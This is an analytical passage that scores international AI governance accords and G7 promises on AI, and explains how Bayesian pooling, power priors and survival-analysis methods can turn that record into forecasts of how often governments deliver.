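Signatories delivered on three of the eleven accords. Four promises are not yet due, four accords cannot be judged, and none has clearly failed. The delivery rate is 100% of the three accords with a result, 27% of all eleven, or 64% of all eleven if every promise not yet due is kept. How to treat those promises is a separate question, but each percentage should be quoted with its denominator.

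The three successes are also very similar. Governments said they would start a process, hold another meeting and form a network, and they did. Officials can do all three without asking a company, a parliament or an army to change anything. The network that grew out of Seoul has at least lasted. It began work in November 2024, and the Paris Declaration gives it a role under its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

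The later G7 texts add two promises to the record, both for plans. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, lists the promises G7 leaders have made on AI. In 2024 they said they would launch an action plan on AI at work, and by their next summit they were writing about how to implement it. In June 2025 they asked ministers for a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year, and the energy ministers produced one at their meeting on 30 and 31 October. With these two, governments have delivered five promises out of five, all of them for meetings, networks, processes or plans.

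The Council of Europe convention would be the first success of a different kind if it entered into force. According to the Council of Europe, that requires five ratifications, including at least three by the organisation's member states. The only party that had ratified by October 2026 was the EU, which is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four had ratified in December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027. "Not yet due" is a generous status for the convention, because someone who had asked in September 2024 whether it would be in force within two years would have recorded a failure.

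The other binding agreement is much newer. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). It counts as binding in the table because it creates an intergovernmental organisation, which states normally do by treaty. China Daily, a state newspaper, doesn't give an opening date for the organisation or mention ratification.

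Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration's checkable promise is modest. It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Working groups are the kind of thing governments have delivered so far. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics call the wider initiative non-binding and unfocused, and working groups can meet without resolving either complaint.

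The "no verdict" rows reflect a lack of public evidence, not failures. Under the American declaration on military AI, states should review weapons for legality, train the people who use them and keep senior officials involved. Some armed forces probably do all of this and some probably don't, but they rarely publish enough for an outsider to tell.

### What the Paris Declaration asks for

The Paris Declaration needs a closer reading than the other accords because its promises vary greatly in how easily anyone could check them. The text that the Government of the Netherlands published has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. In each, the signatories "commit" or "agree" to some things and only "recognise" or "acknowledge" others.

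The first part contains the most concrete promise, the shared repository, and a request that signatories publish their findings in a standardised format. The repository "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The word "could" makes all of these optional. A web page with one benchmarking tool might satisfy the text, so a forecaster has to decide in advance how much would be enough.

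The first part also commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". A scorer could easily be too generous here, because a government could present an existing framework as the common one.

The promises about responsibility are more demanding. All the signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and to have independent third parties carry out evaluations. Developers of frontier models also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. These promises constrain conduct and could be expensive to keep, but they are hard to verify. An outsider can check whether a company has published a list of known risks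 but not whether the list is complete, and only someone with access to the company's systems could test a shutdown mechanism. The promise about safety standards also doesn't bind a government whose authorities haven't set or recognised any rigorous ones.

In the third part, governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. This is the clearest promise the governments make on their own, and it is easy to check country by country. The part on reporting incidents is much weaker, because the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which no government could be shown to have violated.

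None of these promises has a deadline. The table uses the repository because it is a single product that will exist or not. The whistleblower channels would also have been a fair choice, though that promise is easier to keep. A forecaster who picked the shutdown mechanisms would probably never be able to decide whether the promise had been kept.

### How G7 promises on AI have scored

The G7 Research Group is the only body in this record that has scored governments on AI promises year after year. Kirton, its director, reports an average score of 92% for the four AI promises the group had assessed from summits up to 2023. Reports on the next two summits assess three more promises.

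| Summit | AI promise that the group scored | Score | All promises scored from that summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% | |
| 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practices | 100% | |
| 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centred approach | 94% | 90% |
| 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima Process by the end of the year | 100% | 96% |
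| 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% | 92% |
| 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | 88% | 80% |
| 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | 80% |

The average for all seven is 91%. Only the last four fall in the period from 2023 to 2026, and they average 92%.

Kirton compares the 92% with the 78% average for G7 promises on all subjects since the group began, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise on AI. This comparison overstates AI's advantage. Scores were unusually high across the board in 2021, 2023 and 2024, so much of the 14-point gap comes from comparing recent promises with old ones. AI promises beat the average for their own summit by only 2 to 8 points, and with one or two AI promises per summit, a gap that small could easily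 be chance. According to the summit publication *G7 France*, the 22 assessed promises in the wider digital category averaged 74%, slightly below the figure for all subjects.

The percentages give half credit for partial compliance, so the members' individual scores are more informative. Of the 32 scores for the four promises since 2023 (eight members on each), 27 (84%) are full compliance, five are partial, and none is non-compliance. In the 2025 round alone, members complied fully with AI promises in 12 of 16 cases (75%), compared with 66% across all twenty promises that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen cover, so any advantage AI promises have is modest.

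The group issues an interim report about six months after each summit, and its scores are lower than the final ones. The scores for all three of the latest AI promises rose between the two reports, from 88% to 94% for AI at work, from 75% to 88% for small firms, and from 81% to 88% for energy.

By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made 57 AI commitments from 2018 to 2024, and their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity added 47. The group scored only seven of these 104 as AI promises. It also scored promises on digital divides from 2024 and 2025, at 94% each. Kirton lists both among the AI commitments, though neither mentions AI. The selection didn't favour promises of checkable products. From the 25 AI commitments of 2024, the group scored the promise about inclusiveness rather than the action plan on AI at work or the "brand" to identify organisations that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct.

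### Documents, conduct and vague promises

In *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) gave full marks for that promise to any member that took at least four "strong actions" towards inclusive and equal opportunities in work involving AI. Reskilling programmes, research funding and teaching children about AI all counted. This standard was not hard to meet, since a large government could probably list four such actions even if the promise had not influenced its policy. Every member got full marks except France, which got partial credit.

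Dropping vague promises barely changes the G7 average. Excluding inclusiveness at work and AI in energy systems leaves only two of the four promises since 2023, the Hiroshima Process at 100% and investment in small firms at 88%, which average 94%. The Hiroshima promise was to start a discussion, and the investment promise was to keep spending money on something governments wanted anyway. Neither required a government to stop doing anything or to accept inspection.

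Governments delivered all five of the meetings, networks, processes and plans that have come due. The record has no scored outcomes for promises that would constrain what a government or its armed forces do with AI. It would be a mistake to use the five-out-of-five rate to estimate how often governments keep promises of that kind.

The best available substitute is a study of companies rather than states. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made between July 2023 and July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people for reporting flaws in its AI systems, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year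 after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

The 53% is probably lower than the companies' real rate of compliance. A company got no point if the researchers found no public documentation, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

Even so, the differences between indicators are large, and they follow the line between joining something and changing something. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information. Under the same commitment, only two (12.5%) had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is good advertising. On protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores that it describes fit the 17%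 in the abstract.)

Some companies also scored highly without taking any action. The commitment on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated images and audio, had the highest average, at 92%, but half of the companies met its indicators only because they made no image or audio models. Without that commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

Governments have different motives from companies and disclose different things, so a forecaster shouldn't apply these percentages to them. But all 16 companies joined a forum while only two shared much with the government, so governments will probably also be better at setting up bodies than at giving those bodies anything sensitive.

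### Mistakes that would bias the count

The easiest mistake is to credit an accord with things that were going to happen anyway. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 welcomed a platform for public-interest AI that its founders had already launched. Counting the launch as a kept promise would add a success that was never in doubt. The whistleblower channels in the 2026 Paris Declaration are a subtler case. EU law already requires member states to run external reporting channels for many kinds of wrongdoing, so Finland, France and the Netherlands had much of what they needed before they signed. A useful check is whether the item was already funded, scheduled or legally required on the day of signature. If so, it can still count in a forecast of delivery, provided that the promise being forecast has the same head start, but it is almost no evidence of the accord's effect.

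Choosing the test after seeing the result is harder to avoid. The table counts the Bletchley declaration as a success because the test is whether governments met again in 2024. In the same declaration, governments also resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on AI safety, which a strict coder could call only partly delivered. Anyone coding these accords in December 2026 already knows which result each test gives, and this was also true for the table above.

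Written criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it. Two of the White House study's researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But if both had awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations, they would have agreed about half the time, so their actual agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, which is a reasonable way to produce a fair score but means that the evidence being scored helped to shape the criteria.

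There is still time to set criteria for the four open accords before their outcomes are known. A coder could write down now that the San Francisco promise succeeds if all five working groups have met by the end of 2027, and fails otherwise. The date is arbitrary, but setting it now keeps anyone from moving it later to suit the outcome. Ideally, a second person would score the result without knowing what the first had decided.

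Leaving out accords with few signatures would do the most damage. The governments that signed them made promises that they can keep or break, even if the major powers' refusal to sign can make the text look like a failed negotiation. Refusing to sign is also not a breach. At the REAIM conference of February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. A year earlier, the United States and the United Kingdom rejected the Paris summit statement, as Kirton notes.

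All four of the accords in the table with no verdict had more than 50 signatories at some point, while none of the other seven has more than 29. Negotiators presumably get 60 or 90 governments to agree by removing anything that one of them might fail to do. Requiring at least 30 signatories would leave only the four accords that cannot be scored and exclude every accord that has produced a result or could still produce one.

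## Combining the two records by Bayesian pooling

In the earlier illustration, a historical success rate of 60% counted as ten observations, and 9 successes among 12 AI accords moved the forecast to 68%. The choice of ten was arbitrary. It should instead depend on how much the rate at which governments keep their promises varies between fields. If it varies little, the AI rate is probably close to 60% too, and twelve accords shouldn't move the forecast far. If it varies a lot, the average of the other fields is a weak guide, and the AI record should get most of the weight.

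### Full, no and partial pooling

Suppose that governments kept 600 of 1,000 promises in other fields. Full pooling adds the 9 of 12 promises kept under the AI accords, which gives 609 out of 1,012, or 60.2%. This would be right if governments kept AI promises at exactly the same rate as all their other promises. No pooling uses only the AI rate of 75%, which would be right if the record in other fields were irrelevant to AI.

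The same governments make promises in all these fields, so the rates should have something in common, but there is no reason for them to be identical. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe partial pooling as a compromise between treating groups as unrelated and treating them as identical. It estimates each group's rate from its own data and the combined data of the other groups.

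How far to compromise depends on the between-class spread, τ, which is the standard deviation of the true rates across fields (roughly, how far a typical field is from the average). Full pooling assumes that τ is zero. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) labels no pooling as the case where τ is infinite. Success rates must be between 0% and 100%, so their spread can't be infinite. If the average is 60%, the largest possible τ is 49 points, which would require governments to keep every promise in some fields and none in others.

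### Why a noisy estimate should move towards the average

Data on whaling or missiles can change an estimate about AI. The standard explanation of why uses the statistician Donald Rubin's analysis of courses that eight American schools ran to raise scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. Phil (2014), a physicist writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the estimated gain at each school and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

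School A had an estimated gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Rubin assumed that the schools' true gains vary around a common average, and he estimated from the data how much they vary. He rejected both taking the 28 at face value and using 8 as the best estimate for School A, though one could argue for 8 because all eight results are consistent with a single true gain of about 8 points.

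For a given τ, each estimate moves towards the average by a fraction

B = V / (V + τ²)

where V is the square of that estimate's standard error. *Rgbp* (2016), which describes software for such models, calls B the shrinkage factor. The weight left on the school's own result is 1 − B. The table applies the formula with an average of 8 points and a τ of 5 points.

| School | Estimated gain | Standard error | Weight on the school's own result | Partially pooled gain |
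|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 10% | 10.0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 20% | 8.0 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 9% | 7.0 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 17% | 7.8 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 24% | 5.9 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 17% | 6.8 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 20% | 10.0 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 7% | 8.3 |

Schools A and G end up with the same estimate, although A's raw result was 10 points higher, because A's result was less precise. Rubin's full analysis, which averages over many values of τ instead of fixing it at 5, also gives School A an estimated gain of about 10 points, with a 50% chance that the true gain is between 7 and 16.

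Shrinkage makes sense because extreme results from small samples are usually partly luck. The same problem arose in mapping radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota homes. The county with the highest measured level, 500 becquerels per cubic metre, had only two measurements, while no county with more than a hundred measurements exceeded 136. The partially pooled estimate for the county with two measurements was 192, still above the typical county but far below 500. Likewise, if an AI record has only a handful of outcomes and all are successes, its perfect success rate is probably partly luck.

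A reader of Phil's post objected that this is circular, since a pooled estimate will look reasonable to anyone who shares the assumptions behind it. The reply was that the radon researchers had tested their model on data held back from it, and that it had predicted better than the unpooled estimates. The reader then pointed out that the test covered only counties with more than 50 measurements. Researchers could run a similar test on treaties by estimating a field's success rate from its first dozen agreements and checking the estimate against the later ones, but nobody can do this for AI yet.

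### The weight on the AI record

For promises that are either delivered or not, the formula needs a small change. Suppose that the true rates in different fields follow a Beta distribution with mean p, written as Beta(mp, m(1 − p)). The number m is the prior weight, meaning how many AI observations the historical record counts as. As *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes, the variance of this distribution is p(1 − p)/(m + 1). The variance of the true rates is also τ² by definition, so

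τ² = p(1 − p)/(m + 1), and therefore m = p(1 − p)/τ² − 1.

If s of n AI promises succeed, the same update as in the earlier illustration gives a posterior mean of

(mp + s)/(m + n) = [m/(n + m)] × p + [n/(n + m)] × (s/n).

The weight on the AI record is therefore n/(n + m). With p = 60% and 9 of 12 AI promises delivered, this weight depends on τ as follows.

| Spread between fields (τ) | Prior weight (m) | Weight on the AI record | Forecast |
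|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95 | 11% | 62% |
| 10 points | 23 | 34% | 65% |
| 15 points | 10 | 55% | 68% |
| 20 points | 5 | 71% | 71% |
| 30 points | 2 | 88% | 73% |

The arbitrary ten amounts to assuming a spread of just under 15 points across fields. That assumption isn't absurd, but it was hidden in the original calculation.

The formula for m doesn't include the number of historical treaties. A database of ten thousand agreements would establish the historical average very precisely, but the main uncertainty is how far AI accords differ from that average, and more data on other fields can't reduce it. Simply adding the records together amounts to setting m to ten thousand, which would be justified only if τ were about half a percentage point.

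Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, prove a version of this for a single historical dataset. If it has n₀ cases, each case should count as a fraction

a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2τ²n₀/σ₀²)

of a new one, where σ₀² is the variance of a single historical observation. Their result is exact for normally distributed data and approximate for yes-or-no outcomes, where σ₀² is p(1 − p), or 0.24 here. With τ at 15 points, a hundred past cases are worth 5.1 new ones and ten thousand are worth 5.3.

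The limit is about five rather than ten because the data come from only one field. That field and AI each deviate from the average, so the gap between them has a variance of 2τ². With J well-measured historical fields, the variance is τ²(1 + 1/J). Substituting this for τ² in the formula for m gives about 7.5 instead of 10 for four fields with a 15-point spread, which raises the weight on the AI record from 55% to 61%. A forecaster would therefore gain more from finding a comparable rate for a new field than from adding another hundred arms control agreements.

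The table also overstates the AI record's current weight, because it assumes twelve resolved outcomes and only three of the eleven accords tabulated so far have a result. With three outcomes and a 15-point spread, the weight would be 24%.

### Estimating the spread between fields

In principle, τ can be estimated from the historical rates. Observed rates differ for two reasons, because the true rates differ and because each one comes from a limited sample. The two variances add up, so

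τ² ≈ (variance of the observed rates) − (average squared standard error).

In an invented example, four fields have delivery rates of 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%, each based on 50 promises. These rates have a standard deviation of 12.9 points, or a variance of 167. Samples of 50 would produce a variance of about 46 by chance alone. Subtracting that leaves 121, so τ is about 11 points, m is about 19, and the forecast for AI is 66%.

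Four fields are too few to estimate reliably how much fields in general differ. If the rates follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed figure. Subtracting the chance variation leaves τ somewhere between about 3 and 48 points. At 3 points, the twelve AI accords would get less than 5% of the weight, and at 48 they would get nearly all of it. With three fields, the top of the range for the standard deviation would be more than six times the observed figure, and with eight it would still be twice that figure.

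The subtraction can also give a negative estimate of τ². In the SAT data, the variance of the eight estimates is 109, while the average squared standard error is 166. The usual fix is to set the estimate of τ² to zero, which means full pooling, but the data are too noisy to show whether the courses worked equally well everywhere.

A Bayesian analysis gives τ its own prior and averages over the values that remain plausible given the data, rather than committing to one. The choice of prior matters most when there are few groups. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior, which makes every value of τ equally likely, unless there are fewer than about five groups. With all eight schools, the uniform prior worked well and supported values of τ below about 20 points. With only the first three schools, it left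 a long tail of unreasonably high values. With one or two groups, it in effect makes the estimate of τ infinite, so no pooling occurs.

For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggests a prior that declines gently, such as the half-Cauchy, whose density is proportional to 1/(τ² + A²). The scale A should be "high but not off the scale". Gelman set it at 25 points for the three schools, where the true spread was likely to be well below 100, and this removed most of the unreasonable tail. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) also argues for the half-Cauchy as a default. But a 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favours the half-normal, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero.

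The half-normal seems to be a better prior than the half-Cauchy for the spread in success rates. A half-Cauchy with a scale of 15 points puts 19% of its probability on spreads above 49 points, which are impossible when the average rate is 60%. A half-normal with the same scale puts about 0.1% there. Its median is 10 points, and 95% of its probability is below 29, which seems like a reasonable belief for a forecaster to hold before seeing any data.

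A prior that allows very large values of τ will make the AI record count for too much. The inverse-gamma prior, once a popular default, pulled τ towards zero in the eight-schools example. Here it would tend to make the AI record count for too little against the historical one.

The AI outcomes provide little evidence about the value of τ. The chance of exactly 9 successes in 12 is about 14% if τ is 5 points and 12% if it is 20 points. A forecaster who initially considers 5, 10, 15 and 20 points equally likely, then updates on the 9 successes in 12, arrives at a forecast of 66%.

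Estimating τ from data would require the same outcome measured in the same way across several fields, and no such data seem to exist. For now, forecasters have to choose τ by judgement, and a forecast should state the value used.

### How medical statistics borrows from past trials

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A new trial may have a small placebo group, while earlier trials of the same disease gave placebos to hundreds of patients. Borrowing those earlier results can make the new trial smaller and quicker, but can mislead if the new patients differ from the old ones. This borrowing is now close to routine. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, that covers it.

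One method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define as

π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ).

Here θ is the unknown rate, D₀ is the historical data, L is the likelihood, and π₀ is the analyst's belief before seeing any data. The exponent a₀ ranges from 0, where the historical data have no influence, to 1, where each past case counts as much as a new one. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, a₀ multiplies the counts. With x past successes, y past failures and an initial prior of Beta(c, d), the result is Beta(a₀x + c, a₀y + d). If 600 of 1,000 past promises succeeded and a₀ is 0.01, the historical record contributes 6 successes and 4 failures, which is the Beta(6,4) from the earlier illustration.

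The power prior assumes that the old and new cases share a single true rate and that the old ones merely deserve less trust. Discounting the old cases widens the prior but doesn't move its peak, so if governments keep AI promises much less often than other promises, the prior will still be centred too high. Choosing a₀ is also difficult. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two usual approaches, asking experts in advance and measuring how far the old and new data conflict.

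The choice of prior for a₀ can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 183 patients, borrowing from an earlier trial with 823. They treated a₀ as unknown and tried five priors for it. When the posterior mean of a₀ was 0.02, the estimated benefit was small and the 95% interval easily included zero. When it was 0.53, the estimate was three times as large and the interval just excluded zero. The interval included zero under all three intermediate priors. Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single set of prior parameters, which applies at least as strongly to accords.

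The meta-analytic-predictive prior is closer to partial pooling. It starts from a model of how the past trials differ,

θ₁, …, θ_J, θ_new ~ N(μ, τ²),

where each θ is one trial's true rate expressed as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the limits at 0% and 100%. The analyst fits μ and τ to the past trials and then predicts θ_new. That prediction, with all its uncertainty, is the prior for the new trial. It assumes that the new trial is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing known in advance and relevant to the outcome distinguishes it from them. (A robust version, due to Schmidli and colleagues, mixes in a vague prior in case this assumption fails.)

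*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. The trial assigned 24 patients to the drug and only 6 to a placebo, because eight earlier trials had followed 513 patients on placebos. Between 12% and 37% of those patients had responded, depending on the trial. Full pooling would have put the placebo response rate at 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 21% to 29%. The meta-analytic-predictive prior had a similar mean, 26%, but a wider 95% range, 11% to 46%. By the measure Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer, the 513 earlier patients were worth about 36 to 38 new ones.

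They used a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 for τ on the log-odds scale, and warned that a uniform prior with a large upper limit would in effect discard the historical data. Near a rate of 60%, one unit of log-odds is roughly 24 percentage points, so their prior has a median spread of about 16 points. If the same prior suited promises by governments, m would be about eight to ten. This only slightly supports the 15-point row in the table, because spinal disease is no guide to how much treaty fields differ.

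The figure of 36 to 38 is an effective sample size, the number of new observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior it is usually a + b, which is what m measures. For other shapes, Morita, Thall and Müller proposed a definition in 2008. They start from a nearly empty prior with the same mean and ask how many observations would make it as informative as the actual prior. In symbols, the effective sample size is the m that minimises

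| i(p₀) + E[i_F(Y_m)] − i(p) |

where i(p) is the information in the actual prior, i(p₀) is the information in the nearly empty one, and the middle term is the information expected from m observations, all evaluated at the prior mean. "Information" here means how sharply a curve peaks at that point.

This definition assumes that sharpness at one point represents the whole curve, and it can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. Neuenschwander and colleagues applied it to three approximations of the secukinumab prior that had almost the same mean and range, and got effective sample sizes of 26, 57 and 91 patients. Their alternative averages, over the whole curve, the ratio of prior information to the information in one observation. It also meets the sensible requirement that N new observations raise the expected effective sample size by exactly N.

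A forecaster who uses Beta priors can ignore these refinements and add a and b to get the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. This number is a useful check on overconfidence. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* recommends showing it to experts when eliciting their opinions. Someone who feels fairly sure that AI accords succeed about 60% of the time might hesitate after learning that this much confidence is equivalent to having observed 95 accords.

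### What carries over to treaties

The arithmetic is the same for AI accords as for clinical trials, and in both the method should be fixed before the results are known. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the American draft guidance calls on companies to justify their priors, state explicit success criteria and examine in advance how the design would perform, often by simulation.

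A forecaster can do a small version of that last step by hand. Suppose the true success rate for AI accords is 40%, well below the historical 60%. After twelve independent accords, an estimate that ignores history will typically miss by about 14 points by chance. An estimate that uses an m of 10 will typically miss by 12 points, and one that uses an m of 95 will miss by 18. If the true AI rate is also 60%, the typical errors are 14, 8 and 2 points. A moderate m does better than ignoring history in both cases, while a large m does best when the true rate is 60% but worse than ignoring history when it is 40%.

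The medical setting is better suited to pooling. The eight placebo groups all measured response to a placebo in the same disease, while the treaty record mixes outcomes that scholars defined for different purposes. A meta-analyst can also choose past trials with similar patients. Past treaties may be less comparable, because governments choose their own promises and may choose easier ones in some fields than in others. Patients' outcomes are close to independent, but those of AI accords are less so because the same few governments sign many of them. Finally, a company that doubts its prior can recruit more placebo patients, whereas a forecaster who doubts a treaty base rate has to wait for more outcomes.

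Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to carry over. If a forecaster already knows that most AI accords promise meetings and reports, while most arms control treaties limit weapons, then they can't treat AI as just another field drawn at random. Gelman and colleagues note that a model that includes information about each group shrinks the group's estimate towards the rate predicted for groups of that kind, rather than towards the overall mean. For AI declarations, that would mean pooling towards the rate for other non-binding promises of similar difficulty. The remaining τ should then be smaller, because differences in how much the promises demanded explain some of the variation between fields, so the historical record can have more weight.

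### Shrinking the G7's scores on AI promises

The G7's compliance scores provide real data for the calculation, and they at least measure the historical record and the AI record on the same scale. Kirton's four scores for AI promises up to 2023 average 92%, compared with 78% for G7 promises on all subjects. A forecaster can pool the two records to estimate how much of that 14-point advantage will last.

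The four scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 6 for their average. Suppose that true compliance rates differ between subjects with a τ of 8 points. The weight on the AI average is then

τ²/(τ² + V) = 64/(64 + 35) = 0.65

and the estimate is 78 + 0.65 × 14, or about 87%. About a third of the apparent advantage disappears. This is the same formula as n/(n + m), except that m is now the variance of a single score divided by τ², or 140/64. The all-subject average is therefore worth only about two AI assessments, because a single score is a fairly precise measurement compared with a single yes or no.

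The τ of 8 points is an assumption. With a τ of 4 points, the estimate would be 82%, and with 12 points it would be 89%. Even if 8 is correct, the 95% range for the true AI average runs from about 78% to 96%, so four scores are too few to rule out that AI promises are no different from the rest.

The standard error is also unreliable, because it comes from four scores that can't exceed 100%. The 2018 score of 75% was for workforce reskilling, which is only loosely about AI. Dropping it would raise the estimate to 97%, partly because the average rises and partly because the three remaining scores are close to 100% and so look far more precise than they are. Adding the three AI promises scored since 2023 is a better way to stabilize the estimate, and gives about 89%.

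The 78% may also be the wrong target, because scores on all subjects were high in 2021 and 2023. Pooling the four AI scores towards a recent average of 90% would give an estimate of 91%, leaving almost no AI advantage to explain.

These figures are average scores that give half credit for partial compliance, so none of them is the probability that governments will keep an AI promise. An average of 87% could come from full compliance in 87% of cases and none in the rest, or from full compliance in 74% and partial compliance in 26%.

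## Allowing for the short observation period

The calculations so far treated every AI accord as a success or a failure, but most have not yet succeeded or failed. The oldest of the eleven tabulated accords dates from February 2023, and three are less than six months old.

An early count underestimates delivery and overestimates durability, the two outcomes that forecasters ask about most, because it misses any deliveries and exits that come later.

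### Deliveries that have not arrived yet

Suppose governments have delivered 3 of 12 promises two years after signing. Counting the other nine as failures gives a success rate of 25%, which is too low if some of them are merely late. Excluding the nine as unresolved gives 3 out of 3, or 100%, which is too high because promises without a deadline are then counted only if they are delivered.

The nine are censored, which means that observation stopped before their final outcome was known. To correct for this, a forecaster needs an estimate of how quickly deliveries arrive. If governments deliver 40% of the promises they will ever keep within the first two years, then the 25% delivered so far is 40% of the eventual rate p:

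0.40 × p = 3/12, so p = 0.25/0.40 = 62.5%.

The 40% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. The estimated eventual rate is 83% if only 30% of eventual deliveries arrive within two years, and 42% if 60% do. Even if the 40% were exactly right, 3 deliveries out of 12 would be compatible, allowing for chance, with any eventual rate from about 14% to 100%.

Each promise has a chance of 1 − 0.4p of still being undelivered at two years, so the likelihood of the AI data is proportional to p³(1 − 0.4p)⁹. Combining this with the earlier Beta(6,4) prior, which has a mean of 60%, gives a posterior mean of 61%. Counting the nine undelivered promises as failures would have given 41%, and dropping them would have given 69%.

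The twelve accords should also get less weight than twelve fully resolved ones would. They narrow the forecast only about as much as two or three resolved accords would, because a promise that is still open after two years might be kept late or never kept.

This adjustment is unnecessary if the question has a short deadline. Someone asking whether the Paris repository will be online within two years of the declaration needs the two-year rate, and 3 out of 12 is a fair estimate of that. The 62.5% is an estimate of the chance that the repository will ever appear. Forecasters can easily confuse the two when a promise has no deadline of its own.

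### Accords of different ages

The example assumed that all twelve accords were exactly two years old. Real accords have different ages, and the standard tool for that is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients join a study at different times. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain it as a chain of probabilities. In a cancer trial, the chance of going 45 days without a relapse is the chance of getting through the first 36 days, multiplied by the chance that someone who has done so also gets through the next nine. In symbols,

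S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

where S(tⱼ) is the share still without the event just after time tⱼ, dⱼ is the number of events at that time, and nⱼ is the number of cases still under observation just before it. Each case counts for as long as someone has watched it and then drops out of nⱼ.

For deliveries, the event is good news and S is the share of promises still outstanding. Seven of the eleven AI accords contain a promise that an outsider can check. Governments delivered on the Seoul and Bletchley promises after about six months, with Seoul slightly faster, and the Hiroshima Process had to exist by the end of 2023, between seven and eight months after its May summit. The Council of Europe convention has gone 27 months without entering into force. The other three accords are less than five months old, so they had already dropped out of the calculation before the first delivery. (This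 dates the Hiroshima delivery by its deadline.)

Four accords were under observation at the first delivery, three at the second and two at the third. Multiplying the shares still outstanding after each delivery gives 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25%, so the estimated delivery rate is 75%. Counting every unresolved promise as a failure would give 3 out of 7, or 43%.

The 75% comes from three successes in four accords, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. It also gives no evidence about promises older than 27 months, because nobody has observed one.

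The method also requires what Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring, which means that the cases that drop out must have the same prospects as those that remain. In a clinical trial, patients who withdraw because a drug is making them ill violate this condition. The most recent AI accords promise a new international organisation, a repository and five working groups. The working groups resemble what governments have delivered before, but the organisation and the repository look harder, so the 75% is probably too optimistic for those two.

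### How far an early score predicts a later one

The G7 scores provide some evidence about delays, because the research group examines the same promises twice. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covered what members did up to 28 December 2025, and the final report covered another five months. The average score rose from 75% to 80% between the two reports. Of the 20 promises, 12 scored higher, seven were unchanged and one scored lower.

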